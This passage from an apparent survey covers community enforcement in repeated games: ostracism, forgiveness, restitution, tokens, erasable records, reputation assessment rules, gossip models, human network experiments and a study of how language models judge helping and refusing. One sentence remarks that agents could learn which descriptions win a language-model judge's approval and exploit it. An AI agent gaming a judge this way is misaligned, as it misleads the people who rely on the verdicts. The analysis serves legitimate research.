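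But A won't disclose its own offence, so it may still reach C before B does. As under contagion, this lowers the highest effort to about 13.2, assuming B tells C the truth.

A victim can gain by hiding an offence. Suppose the agents each work at an effort of 13.2, A cheats B, and B then meets C, which has not heard about it. If B reports the offence, B and C both permanently refuse to work with A. B and C then have only each other to work with, so they can sustain an effort of at most 10. B gets 10 today and expects future work worth 100, for a total of 110. If B says nothing, C works at 13.2, and B can shirk and get $13.2 + 13.2^2$, or about 188. B therefore hides the offence and cheats C. If the agents' effort were $a$ instead of 13.2, B would report only if $a + a^2 \le 110$, which means an effort of 10 or less.

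| What agents disclose | Highest effort |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and only victims punish | 10 |
| Everything, because they have to | 20 |
| Everything except their own offences | 13.2 |
| Whatever they choose, under permanent ostracism | 10 |

B is willing to punish A. But B behaved well towards C partly because A would have punished it for cheating C. Once B stops dealing with A for good, A can no longer punish it, so B has less to lose by cheating C.

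Contagion supports a cooperation level of 13.2 in the same triangle because B is expected to cheat C after A has cheated B. Ostracism spares innocent agents, but in this triangle it supports less cooperation than contagion, which harms everyone.

### The theorem and its limits

Under permanent ostracism, innocent agents tell each other everything, cooperate with each other and never again work with an agent they know to be guilty. Ali and Miller prove that no equilibrium of this kind gives any agent a higher expected payoff than bilateral enforcement does, however many agents there are.

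To see why, suppose B and C would work at more than 10 when neither knows of any cheating, but every other agent has cheated B since B last met C. If B discloses this, B and C have only each other left and can't work at more than 10. If B shows C only its older receipts, C works at the higher effort and B can cheat C. The same argument applies to incomplete networks, where no pair can do better than it could on its own. Letting agents make false accusations wouldn't help, because it would only give them more ways to lie.

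The proof relies on an unlikely event, two agents cheating the same victim, because truth-telling must be the best choice in every situation that could arise. Suppose four agents work at level 11. If only A has cheated B, reporting this to C and continuing to work with C and D at level 10 is worth 210 to B. Hiding the offence and cheating both would bring at most about 195, so B reports. If A and D have both cheated B, reporting to C is worth 110 and cheating C is worth 132, so B stays silent. The theorem doesn't cover a convention under which innocent agents stop cooperating once several others have cheated. Ali and Miller (2022) acknowledge this gap in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*.

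Ali and Miller (2016) find that the limit remains even if C rewards B for reporting. If the game is symmetric and the agents normally treat each other alike, neither can earn more from a partnership than in the best bilateral arrangement.

Another solution is for A and B to make simultaneous public announcements after each meeting. If each expects the other to disclose an offence, neither gains by hiding it. But both would prefer that C didn't know about the offence, since each could then cheat C later. If they speak in turn, or if disclosure makes the discloser even slightly worse off, both stay silent.

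Making meeting times public works better, because if C knows that A and B met on Tuesday, it can treat a missing receipt as a sign of guilt. Agents could sign and time-stamp a note before each deal and send it to a public repository, as a referee suggested to Ali and Miller. Permanent ostracism then becomes effective, but only if the receipts also prove how the deal went. If they prove only that a meeting took place, the cheat and its victim will both claim that all went well. Software agents can easily log the time of a deal, but may find it much harder to prove that the work was good.

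### Forgiveness

Victims have more reason to report an agent that cheated them if that agent will eventually return. If A has cheated B and B expects to work with A again, B has more to lose by cheating C instead of reporting A, because the others might forgive A before they forgive B.

Ali and Miller give each agent its own clock, which everyone can see and which rings at random times. When a guilty agent's clock rings, the others forgive it. In a complete graph of $n$ agents, this arrangement improves on permanent ostracism if

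$$r < 2\lambda(n-3).$$

Three agents can't satisfy this condition. Four agents satisfy it if their discount rate is less than twice the rate at which each pair meets, as it is in the example.

The improvement over permanent ostracism can be small. If each clock rings about once in 67 months, the conditions in the proof let four agents work at up to about 10.6 and ten agents at up to about 15.6. Permanent ostracism limits both groups to 10, while forced disclosure would allow 30 and 90, respectively. Faster forgiveness would give victims more to look forward to, but it would also weaken the punishment for cheating.

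The clocks must be independent. If everyone were forgiven on the same signal, B could cheat C and still return at the same time as A, and the scheme would do no better than bilateral enforcement.

In this construction, only a cheat's first victim reports the cheating. The cheat shows later victims evidence of its first offence, so they know they needn't report the cheat themselves. This evidence must be verifiable, because otherwise the cheat could keep its first victim quiet by falsely claiming that there was an earlier one.

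*Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication* (Lippert and Spagnolo, 2011) studies another form of temporary punishment, "multilateral repentance", in networks where relationships carry both favours and news. Innocent agents keep cooperating while the cheat is punished. Lippert and Spagnolo find that contagion isn't the best strategy in their model, because it blocks the flow of information and so delays punishment. They conclude that agents' decisions and the flow of information can't be analysed separately.

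### Restitution

Ali and Miller also construct an equilibrium for three agents in which an agent that has cheated redeems itself by working while its innocent partner shirks. This equilibrium supports at least as much effort as contagion does. They find it difficult to extend to four or more agents, who may disagree about who is guilty.

Miller and Tan design restitution that works on any network. Partners act in turn and normally choose at random who goes first, but a guilty agent must always go first so that its partner can respond at once if the guilty agent does too little. The two efforts are set so that the guilty agent nets zero from each meeting, while its innocent partner nets what it would have expected if no one had cheated. For example, if B normally nets 5 on average from a meeting with A, B still nets 5 after A cheats it, while A nets nothing.

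B therefore has as much to lose by cheating C as it had before, and it loses nothing by telling C the truth. Messages in this model need no evidence, so agents could also make false accusations. An innocent agent neither gains nor loses by doing so, because its own payoffs are the same whoever is guilty. An agent with a grudge or a competitor to harm might therefore lie. The 2021 draft mentions the case of two partners who accuse each other but postpones the formal definition of the strategies.

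A cheat may also try to slow the news by behaving well. Suppose A has cheated B and then meets another partner, K, which hasn't heard about it. If A and K share many other partners, A may prefer to work honestly with K, because K could warn them all if A cheated it. A can then cheat many of these shared partners before they hear. Miller and Tan show that the innocent agents' reports still spread fast enough to deter A from cheating B in the first place.

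### When only one side can cheat

Agents who couldn't profit from cheating have no temptation to hide evidence. Ali and Miller (2022) show this for a market where buyers deal with sellers and also exchange news with other buyers. If buyer and seller act at the same time, the buyer can underpay and the seller can deliver poor quality. Permanent ostracism then supports no more trade than bilateral enforcement, for the same reason as before.

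If the buyer pays first, it can't gain by underpaying, because the seller would deliver nothing. The seller doesn't need to know whether others would punish the buyer, so it treats the buyer the same whatever the buyer reports. The buyer therefore has no reason to hide evidence or make a false accusation, even if nobody can check what it says. The market can then support as much trade as it would if all agents had to tell the truth about others.

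Suppose a good worth $q$ to the buyer costs the seller $c(q)$, and this cost makes up a larger share of the value as quality rises. The highest share that agents can sustain therefore measures how much they can trade. If buyer and seller act at the same time, this share is

$$\frac{c(q)}{q} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

If the buyer pays first and there are $k$ buyers who report truthfully, it is

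$$\frac{c(q)}{q} = \frac{k\lambda - (k-1)rv}{r + k\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the discounted probability that a seller who has cheated one buyer will meet another who hasn't heard.

In a market with two buyers and two sellers, where $r$ and all meeting rates equal 0.1, the share is 25% if both sides act at once. It rises to 50% if the buyer pays first but only victims punish, and to about 56% if the agents also share news. If news travelled instantly, it would be 67%. Most of the improvement in this small market comes from removing the buyer's temptation, and the rest from reporting.

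Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), cited by Ali and Miller, describe a real example from the online marketplace eBay. Buyers and sellers there used to act simultaneously and rate each other, which failed to produce reliable reviews. After the payment service PayPal made it possible to secure the buyer's payment, eBay no longer needed ratings of buyers, and buyers' ratings of sellers now affect what sellers earn. This history fits the theory but doesn't test it, because buyers' fear that sellers would retaliate with bad ratings may also explain the unreliable reviews.

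Formal enforcement on one side of a market can thus make informal enforcement work on the other. For example, when a platform guarantees the buyer's payment, the buyer's reports about sellers become more reliable. In the market of language-model agents that Liu and colleagues simulate, however, both sides can cheat, because the seller receives half the price whatever the quality and the buyer can withhold the other half.

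The result doesn't apply if each agent sometimes buys and sometimes sells, because an agent could then hide evidence to cheat when it next sells. The hospital, the laboratory, the freight company and the insurer are in this position when they exchange favours. The result may also fail if reporting takes effort or provokes the seller.

False accusations are a serious danger if a buyer can profit from threatening to make one. Barron and Guo (2020), whom Ali and Miller discuss, study agents who can commit to such threats. A buyer could demand extra quality in return for not calling the seller a cheat. These threats can destroy honest reporting and end cooperation altogether.

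### Intermediaries that block news

Even a victim that wants to report a cheat needs a path through the network to the cheat's other partners. If the network is a tree, the only path to each of them goes through the cheat.

Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, studies when messages between partners can replace public information, meaning that agents with a given discount factor can achieve any payoffs they could achieve if everyone saw every dealing. When messages need no evidence, this is possible if and only if the network is 2-connected, which means it stays connected when any one agent is removed. News then has at least two separate routes, so no single agent can stop it.

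This result doesn't contradict the finding that victims hide evidence under permanent ostracism. Permanent ostracism requires innocent agents to keep cooperating with each other, while Wolitzky allows any form of punishment. He assumes that agents can impose the worst possible punishment separately on each link, because outsiders can often tell that something went wrong between two agents but not which one was responsible.

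The table compares his condition with the insurance model of Bloch and colleagues, in which patient agents share equally and victims' reports travel $q$ links.

| Network of four | Messages can replace public information | Insurance holds when |
|---|---|---|
| Line | no | $q \ge 0$ |
| Star | no | $q \ge 0$ |
| Triangle with one agent attached | no | $q \ge 1$ |
| Square | yes | $q \ge 2$ |
| Square with one diagonal | yes | $q \ge 2$ |
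| Complete graph | yes | $q \ge 1$ |

Intermediaries in a tree network can block news. In the insurance model, however, trees can sustain cooperation without any reports, because a victim acting alone can cut a cheat off from part of the group.

But even a tree, which needs no reports of cheating, depends on honest information about transfers. Suppose that in the line A–B–C–D, A has four spare hours and the others have none. A sends three to B, which should pass two on to C. If C can't see what A sent, B can claim that A had nothing to spare and keep all three. Nobody punishes B, because A knows what it sent but has no link to C or D, while C and D don't know that B owes them anything. Bloch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that partners can observe each other's transfers to and from third parties.

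### What tokens add

Wolitzky shows that agents in any network, including trees, can replace public information if they can pass each other tokens as well as messages. The tokens are identical, have no use of their own and can be divided into any fraction. An agent can claim anything in a message, but it can't hand over more tokens than it has, so it can hide good news but not invent it.

In the line A–B–C, A and C start with tokens and B starts with none. When B treats A well, A gives it some tokens, which B can pass to C as evidence that it did so. If B cheats A, B has no tokens to pass on, so it must treat A well to keep C's cooperation. In larger networks, the agents need more complicated sequences of transfers to prevent those in the middle from misrepresenting what they know.

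When a token is missing, C can't tell from that alone whether B behaved badly or A withheld the token even though B behaved well. A can therefore falsely accuse B by withholding a token, and C won't know which of them to punish without other information.

The tokens must be divisible so that agents can keep scaling down their transfers and never run out. Everyone must also know how many tokens each agent started with. If B might have had a secret supply, C could learn nothing from receiving tokens.

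The tokens resemble money, and economists who study the foundations of money have long argued that it partly serves as a substitute for a public record. Wolitzky doesn't offer a theory of how people use money. Ordinary payments between software agents would probably make poor tokens, because an agent can earn or borrow money elsewhere. Special tokens with a known starting supply would come closer to his model, as long as agents couldn't get them from outside the network.

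### Records that agents can change

Agents may be able to alter their own entries in a public record, so the record may not replace victims' reports. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies a very large population in which agents meet a new partner each period and see that partner's record. Unlike the victims in the models above, who hide what another agent did to them, these agents hide their own behaviour, for example by persuading a customer to delete a bad review. They may also be able to add entries, such as fake good reviews.

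Pei proves that agents who expect to remain active for long enough almost never cooperate if they can erase entries from their own records. An agent can always delete its latest entry and restore its previous record, so its prospects never get worse. It will help someone only if the new entry improves its prospects by enough to make up for what it loses by helping, and there is a limit to how good its prospects can become.

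Suppose agents play the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and value next period's payoff at 90% of this period's. An agent's future can be worth at most 30, which it would get if everyone always helped it and it never helped anyone. Each favour costs the agent 1 today, so it must raise the value of the agent's future from the next period onwards by at least $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. This can happen at most 27 times, however long the agent remains active. If agents stay active for 100 periods on average, they can help in at most about 22% of meetings. The limit falls to about 2.6% for 1,000 periods and about 0.27% for 10,000.

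Here, an agent that expects to stay active longer has more reason to cheat, because it can benefit from its good record for longer after it stops helping. Usually a long future discourages cheating, since the agent has more to lose.

Adding entries has a similar effect when the record is noisy. An agent that can add entries can give itself today the record it would have tomorrow, so its prospects can only stay the same or get worse. The threat of a bad entry can motivate it to help, but in a noisy record, agents that help sometimes get bad entries too. Their prospects decline until another bad entry would hardly make them worse off. If the record has no noise and agents can't erase anything, full cooperation is possible. Fake praise then does no harm, because it can't hide a real refusal.

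Agents with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation, depending on the game. If they can erase entries, cooperation requires that an agent gain more by refusing to help when its partner helps than when its partner refuses. New agents then help until they have earned one good entry, and then never help again. This works only while there are enough new agents. If agents can add entries instead, cooperation requires that an agent gain more by refusing when its partner also refuses than when its partner helps.

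The donation game meets neither condition, because helping costs the same whatever the partner does. Pei shows that in such games agents never help if they can erase entries, or if they can add entries to a noisy record. The result covers equilibria that survive small random differences in agents' payoffs, and it assumes that each entry depends only on the agent's own action. The percentages above are therefore upper limits, and under these conditions cooperation is zero.

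If a platform wipes some agents' records at random in each period, those agents start again as newcomers, which shortens their effective lifespans. This may prevent cooperation from collapsing entirely in some games, but it can never produce full cooperation. Blocking manipulation only occasionally doesn't help much either, because long-lived agents still rarely cooperate if they can erase entries in a large enough share of periods.

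Pei's agents can delete records without being caught because their partners don't know how long an agent has been active. An empty record could belong to a newcomer or to an old agent that has erased everything. The public repository that Ali and Miller discuss would remove this doubt, because its time stamps would show how many deals an agent had made and which results were missing.

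## Rules for turning past behaviour into a reputation

Even when records are complete and honest, agents must judge the behaviour they describe. A refusal to help may be unprovoked or a fair response to another agent's offence. This judgement matters most when agents may never meet again, because then the only selfish reason to help is to be treated better by strangers later. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

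*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* distinguishes two kinds of rule in a reputation system. An action rule determines how an agent treats others based on their reputations, and an assessment rule determines how an action changes the reputation of the agent that took it. The usual action rule is to help agents with a good reputation and refuse to help those with a bad one. Agents that follow this rule are called discriminators.

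Suppose a large marketplace pairs agents at random in every period, and each agent can give up 1 to give its partner 3. Reputations are public. An agent that refuses a good partner saves 1 today but gets a bad reputation, so its next partner refuses it and it loses 3. If it helps that next partner anyway, it regains its good reputation. An agent therefore gains nothing by refusing a good partner if the discount factor is at least one third, which is also the threshold for two agents that meet every period. This works only if agents can refuse a partner with a bad reputation without getting one themselves.

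### One refusal under four rules

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' judgements with four assessment rules. The table shows the reputation an agent earns under each rule.

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
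| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Suppose the freight company's agent (C) has refused to help the hospital's agent (A) for no good reason and now has a bad reputation. C then asks the laboratory's agent (B) for a favour, and B refuses because of that reputation.

Under image scoring, B also gets a bad reputation for refusing C, because only B's action counts, not C's reputation. If the insurer's agent (D) meets B next, it refuses B and gets a bad reputation as well, although only C has cheated. B could avoid this by helping C, but then C would go unpunished.

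Under simple standing, B's refusal is justified and B stays good, so D helps B. Stern judging has the same result, but B would have become bad if it had helped C. Under shunning, B becomes bad whether or not it helps C.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that image scoring also gives agents no firm reason to discriminate. Suppose a good reputation is worth $V$ more to B than a bad one, and helping lowers B's immediate payoff by 1. Under image scoring, helping earns a good reputation whether the recipient is good or bad, so B should help everyone if $V$ is more than 1 and no one if it is less. B is willing to help good agents and refuse bad ones only if $V$ is exactly 1. Under simple standing, refusing a good agent gives B a bad reputation but refusing a bad agent does not, so discriminating is the best choice whenever $V$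 is more than 1.

### What the "leading eight" have in common

The rules in the table ignore the reputation an agent had before it acted. Ohtsuki and Iwasa considered rules that also use it, and found eight that sustain cooperation particularly well. According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, these "leading eight" produce full cooperation as errors become rare. They also form a strict equilibrium when the error rate is small, so any agent that deviates alone does worse.

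All eight agree on these judgements:

- An agent that helps a good agent is good, even if it was bad before, so a cheat can redeem itself.
- An agent that refuses a good agent is bad.
- A good agent that refuses a bad agent stays good.

These rules differ in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps another bad agent, and a bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent. Each of the three can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because both judge a good agent as bad when it refuses to help a bad one.

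### How one error divides observers

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed a public score, which *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes as a central authority that records everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. If the authority mistakes C's help for a refusal, C gets an undeserved bad reputation, but everyone agrees about it. Under stern judging, C's next partner refuses to help C and keeps its good reputation. C then regains its own good reputation by helping that partner, so it loses one favour because of the error.

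When agents form private opinions instead, the same error can spread. Suppose all four agents use stern judging and consider one another good. C helps A, but B mistakes this for a refusal and now considers C bad. Then D helps C. A still considers D good, because A considers C good, but B considers D bad for helping a bad agent. When A helps D, B considers A bad for the same reason. Finally, B refuses to help A, and the other three, who consider A good, conclude that B is bad. B and the other three now consider each other bad, although every judgement after the first followed the rule correctly.

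The disagreement might have ended sooner if C had helped D while B still considered D good, because B would then have considered C good again. In a large population, however, errors under stern judging spread faster than they disappear. If everyone is a discriminator and a small share $s$ of all opinions are bad, an observer can misjudge an agent in two ways. The agent may refuse a recipient that it considers bad and the observer considers good, or help a recipient that it considers good and the observer considers bad. Each happens with probability about $s$, so about $2s$ of the next opinions are bad. The share keeps growing until half of all opinions are bad, however rare the original errors were.

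At that point an agent's reputation no longer depends on its behaviour. An agent that always refuses to help also has a good reputation with half the population, and it avoids the cost of helping. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, it averages 1.5 per meeting, while discriminators average 1.

Under image scoring, B's error wouldn't have affected its opinion of D or A, because observers ignore their opinion of the recipient. Simple standing is in between, because helping always earns a good reputation and so disagreement spreads only through refusals. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, private and noisy opinions can split a population that uses the leading eight into groups that hardly cooperate with each other. The article finds that grading opinions more finely than good and bad can help.

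### How much gossip restores agreement

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip agents need to restore agreement about reputations. Each agent first forms a private opinion of every other agent by observing one of its actions. The agents then gossip for $T$ rounds. In each round, every agent asks a randomly chosen peer about a third agent and adopts that peer's opinion. The agents repeat both steps until reputations settle, and then imitate strategies that earn more.

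In a population of $N$ agents, the probability that two agents copy the same peer in a given round is $1/N$. Each round therefore removes a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining disagreement, and after $T$ rounds about $e^{-T/N}$ of the original disagreement is left. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) notes that this copying increases agreement without changing the average reputation. Reputations improve afterwards because agents that agree about a recipient make fewer mistakes when they next judge each other.

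Suppose everyone is a discriminator, agents always manage to help when they intend to, and observers misjudge an action with probability $u$. Under stern judging, the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues then implies that the share $r$ of good opinions satisfies

$$r = (1-u) - 2(1-2u)\,r(1-r)\,e^{-T/N}.$$

The table gives results for 100 agents with an error rate of 1%, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. The agent that always refuses is rare in a population of discriminators.

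| Rounds of gossip | Share who consider a discriminator good | Share who consider a constant refuser good | Discriminator's payoff | Constant refuser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 61% | 39% | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 70 | 91% | 10% | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 99% | 2% | 1.98 | 0.06 |

Constant refusers stop doing better than discriminators after about 19 rounds. When errors are very rare, the minimum is approximately

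$$T^* = -N \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{c}{2b}\right).$$

If the benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, 100 agents need at least about 41 rounds of gossip. But this minimum number of rounds only keeps agents that always refuse from spreading. After 20 rounds, discriminators still refuse each other in about 39% of cases. To stop errors from multiplying, gossip must halve disagreement, which takes about $0.69N$ rounds.

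The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the population, so 1,000 agents need ten times as many rounds as 100 agents. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let agents consult a single source, each with probability $Q$, and show that this is mathematically equivalent to gossip among peers. Two agents are sure to agree only if both consulted the source, so disagreement is multiplied by $1 - Q^2$. In the example, a $Q$ of about 42% is enough to stop agents that always refuse to cooperate from spreading, whatever the population size. In a large marketplace, a shared rating service may therefore be a more practical way to reach agreement than messages between pairs of agents.

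These figures are for agents that pass on their opinions accurately and honestly. *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024), a University of Pennsylvania summary of this research, reports that noisier gossip has to last longer to foster cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and strength of the bias.

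Agents can also reach agreement without gossip by looking at more evidence. In a method called "look twice, forgive once", an observer checks two of an agent's actions and considers the agent good if at least one was good. With stern judging and the same 1% error rate, more than 99% of agents would consider a discriminator good, and only about 2% would consider a constant refuser good. The trade magazine Lab Manager quotes Plotkin as saying that the method creates enough agreement even when people use different assessment rules.

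Most of these models assume that any agent can meet any other. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) tested these eight norms with local information instead. The norms withstood selfish agents in most scenarios and still supported a high level of cooperation.

### When records show only an agent's own actions

Standing requires a lot of information. To judge whether B was right to refuse C, an observer must know C's reputation, which depends on how C treated others, on their reputations at the time, and so on. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) examines what cooperation agents can sustain with simpler records that nobody can alter. As in Pei's model, partners are strangers who see only each other's records. They choose at the same time whether to help.

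If a record contains only the agent's own actions, the answer depends on two numbers, $g$ and $l$. With payoffs scaled so that each agent gets 1 if both help and 0 if neither does, $g$ is the extra gain from refusing a partner that helps, and $l$ is the loss from helping a partner that refuses. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, $g$ and $l$ are both 0.5.

If $g \ge l$, as in every donation game, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to refuse. Refusing harms an agent's record by the same amount whoever the partner is. An agent that helps partners that help, in order to protect its record, will therefore also help partners that refuse, so it never punishes anyone.

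Cooperation is possible if an agent loses enough by helping alone. Suppose two agents each clean half of a dataset that is worthless unless both halves are clean. An agent that cleans its half alone wastes its effort, so $l$ may be well above $g$. The same threat to its record can then make an agent work with a reliable partner but not with an unreliable one.

Clark and colleagues (2019) study a simple strategy for such games. A record counts an agent's refusals, including any recorded by mistake, and is good while the count is below a limit $K$. Two agents help each other only if both have good records. If $K$ is too low, errors eventually give almost every long-lived agent a bad record. If $K$ is too high, an agent with a clean record can refuse several times without consequences. When agents live long and errors are rare, the best choice of $K$ sustains cooperation if $g < l/(1+l)$, and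 the share of agents with good records can then approach $l/(1+l)$. For $g = 0.5$ and $l = 2.5$, that is about 71%.

More complicated strategies do better. The 2021 paper proves that the share of cooperation can approach 100% if $g < l$ and either $g < 1$ or $l > g + g^2$. Otherwise everyone always refuses. This result assumes that two partners never play one equilibrium of their meeting when another would be better for both. When $g$ is 1 or more, some agents must also help partners that refuse them, so that not too many agents end up with bad records.

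If the record also shows what each partner did, cooperation is possible for all values of $g$ and $l$, including those of the donation game. Agents can then treat a refusal as justified if the partner refused too, without knowing anything about the partner's earlier partners. This depends on both agents acting at the same time. Clark and colleagues find that such records can't sustain cooperation in a strict equilibrium if an agent can act before its partner responds. When only one agent needs a favour, the recipient takes no action that could show whether a refusal was justified, so the record would also have to include the recipient's reputation.

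Records of an agent's own actions are enough, however, if agents can decline a deal. Both agents get less from declining than from cooperating, so nobody gains by declining to deal with a partner that would cooperate. Agents can therefore avoid a known cheat without harming their own records, as long as those records distinguish a declined deal from a broken promise. A feedback registry for software agents could make this distinction more easily than it could trace the reputation of every past partner.

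### Language models as judges

The owner of a marketplace might instead ask a language model whether an agent behaved well. Pires and colleagues tested which assessment rules 21 language models apply, using 43,200 prompts about people. Each prompt gives the model's supposed earlier opinion of one person, good or bad, and says whether a second person helped or refused to help them. The model must then judge the second person "good" or "bad". The prompts combine five wordings, nine contexts and 16 names that suggest different genders and regions. Some contexts state what the helper would give up and what the recipient would gain, while others mention no specific request.

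All the models except Llama 2 7B largely agreed that helping good people is good and refusing to help them is bad. They disagreed about how to treat bad people. The table shows how often six of the models judged that the person who acted was good.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
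| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | None, as almost everyone is good |

Most of the 21 models fell between image scoring and simple standing. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, but models from the same developer could differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of 62% of refusals to help a bad person, while Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 14%. All of these models were released in early 2025 or earlier, so current models may judge differently.

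The judgements also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted the average judgement by up to almost 10%. On average, the models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Context had a larger effect, and the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person when the request was specific and its costs and benefits were clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B often gave answers that Pires and colleagues couldn't use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 did this mostly when judging refusals to help, so their averages for refusals may be unrepresentative.

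Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that all adopt the verdicts of one language model. Each agent always helps, always refuses, or helps only those with a good reputation, and agents tend to imitate strategies that earn more. With a public score, a benefit of five times the cost and error rates of 1%, agents helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts produced the most cooperation of any model's. GPT-4o's produced little, even though its judgements of how agents treated bad people were close to simple standing, because it approved of one in five refusals to help a good person.

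The ranking changed when agents held private opinions and did not gossip. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B fell almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku still supported a moderate level. Newer models' shift towards simple standing would therefore increase cooperation where everyone shares one score and reduce it where agents keep separate opinions. Agents using the same language model can still disagree, because the model's judgement depends on the information each agent has given it about the recipient.

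When the approval rate is 50%, the simulation decides each judgement by a coin toss. But Pires and colleagues set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so most of the variation came from the names, wordings and contexts. Two agents that describe the same event in the same way would therefore probably get the same verdict, and an agent could learn which descriptions win approval and use them to its advantage.

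Owners can influence the verdicts through instructions, though not always as they intend. Pires and colleagues tested four kinds of instruction on four models. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of people who helped a good person fell from 85% to 2%. When they told the models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusals to help a bad person fell from 70% to 44%. In the simulation, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public. A marketplace with a shared score could therefore reduce cooperation by asking its judge to promote it.

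## Experiments with people on fixed and changing networks

The models so far assume that agents keep their promises because they foresee what they would lose by cheating. To test whether people behave this way, researchers can pay volunteers according to their choices and control who is linked to whom.

### Fixed networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through an online labour market and placed 24 at a time in one of five networks. Every player had five partners, but clustering ranged from 1.00 in a network of four separate groups, where everyone in a group was connected to everyone else in it, to 0.09 in a random network. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The program increased each contribution and split it equally among the contributor and their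 partners, so contributing earned the group more points but left the contributor with fewer. After each round, players saw what each partner had contributed.

Over 23 games, contributions declined similarly in all five networks. They did not differ significantly between networks in any round (smallest p = 0.17).

In 30 further games, a computer played four of the 24 positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. People contributed more when the computer contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing. Links between a player's partners made their contributions more alike, but not higher on average, because people copied selfishness as readily as generosity. In another 20 games, the computer players that contributed everything were next to each other in the network. People two links away from them contributed no more than in games without computer players, and people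 linked to two of them contributed less than people linked to one.

Cassar (2007) had earlier reported significant differences between networks of 18 players. Suri and Watts point out that groups that started with more cooperation tended to stay ahead, and that Cassar's networks differed about as much in the first 20 rounds as they did later. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* cites other experiments that found no effect of a fixed structure, but notes that Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis (2014) found some effect when the benefits of cooperation were large enough.

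### Why the structure may not have mattered

Suri and Watts tested whether people who cooperate only when others do would reinforce each other in clustered networks. Their design doesn't test most of the repeated-game theory.

The game had a fixed end after ten rounds, so self-interested players had no reason to contribute, whatever the network. People contributed anyway, so they must have had other motives or not reasoned ahead to the last round. Each player also chose a single contribution for all five partners, so anyone who wanted to punish one partner had to punish the other four as well.

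Players saw only their own five partners, so every position in every network looked the same to them. They couldn't know whether two of their partners were linked to each other and might react together.

The network also didn't change how many people could punish a player. Players benefited only from their five partners, who saw every contribution immediately. Wolitzky's model, in which the speed of detection matters, therefore gives the same highest contribution in all five networks, so it would predict Suri and Watts's result.

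### Learning how partners treat others

In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) tested community enforcement more directly. They put 156 students at two American universities into groups of six for 40 periods. In each period, the computer matched every player with two others, and a player could cooperate with one and defect against the other. Each player in a pair earned 40 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned nothing. Players in half of the groups learned only the results of their own games, while those in the other half saw everyone's results.

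With these payoffs, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 5/7 if only victims punish a defector, but 1/2 is enough if everyone does. Yet showing players everyone's results made almost no difference to cooperation in the combined data (p = 0.82). With full information, cooperation was slightly lower at one university and slightly higher at the other. Players were also no more cooperative when they first met, although the fear of a bad reputation should already have had an effect then.

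The theory predicts a difference only for players whose discount factor is between 1/2 and 5/7. In a 40-period game, players could be almost certain for most of the game that another period would follow, which puts their discount factor above both thresholds. If they instead reasoned backwards from the last period, they should have defected under both conditions. A sharper test would end the game with 40% probability after each period, giving a discount factor of 0.6. But these games would last only two or three periods on average, and Corten and colleagues wanted longer ones so that reputations could form.

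They suggest that accidental or careless defections may also have cancelled out the benefit of information, because more people can retaliate when everyone sees a defection. Players may also have had too much information to process. In a simpler experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, information about partners' other games raised cooperation by about 19 percentage points, though that analysis included no significance tests.

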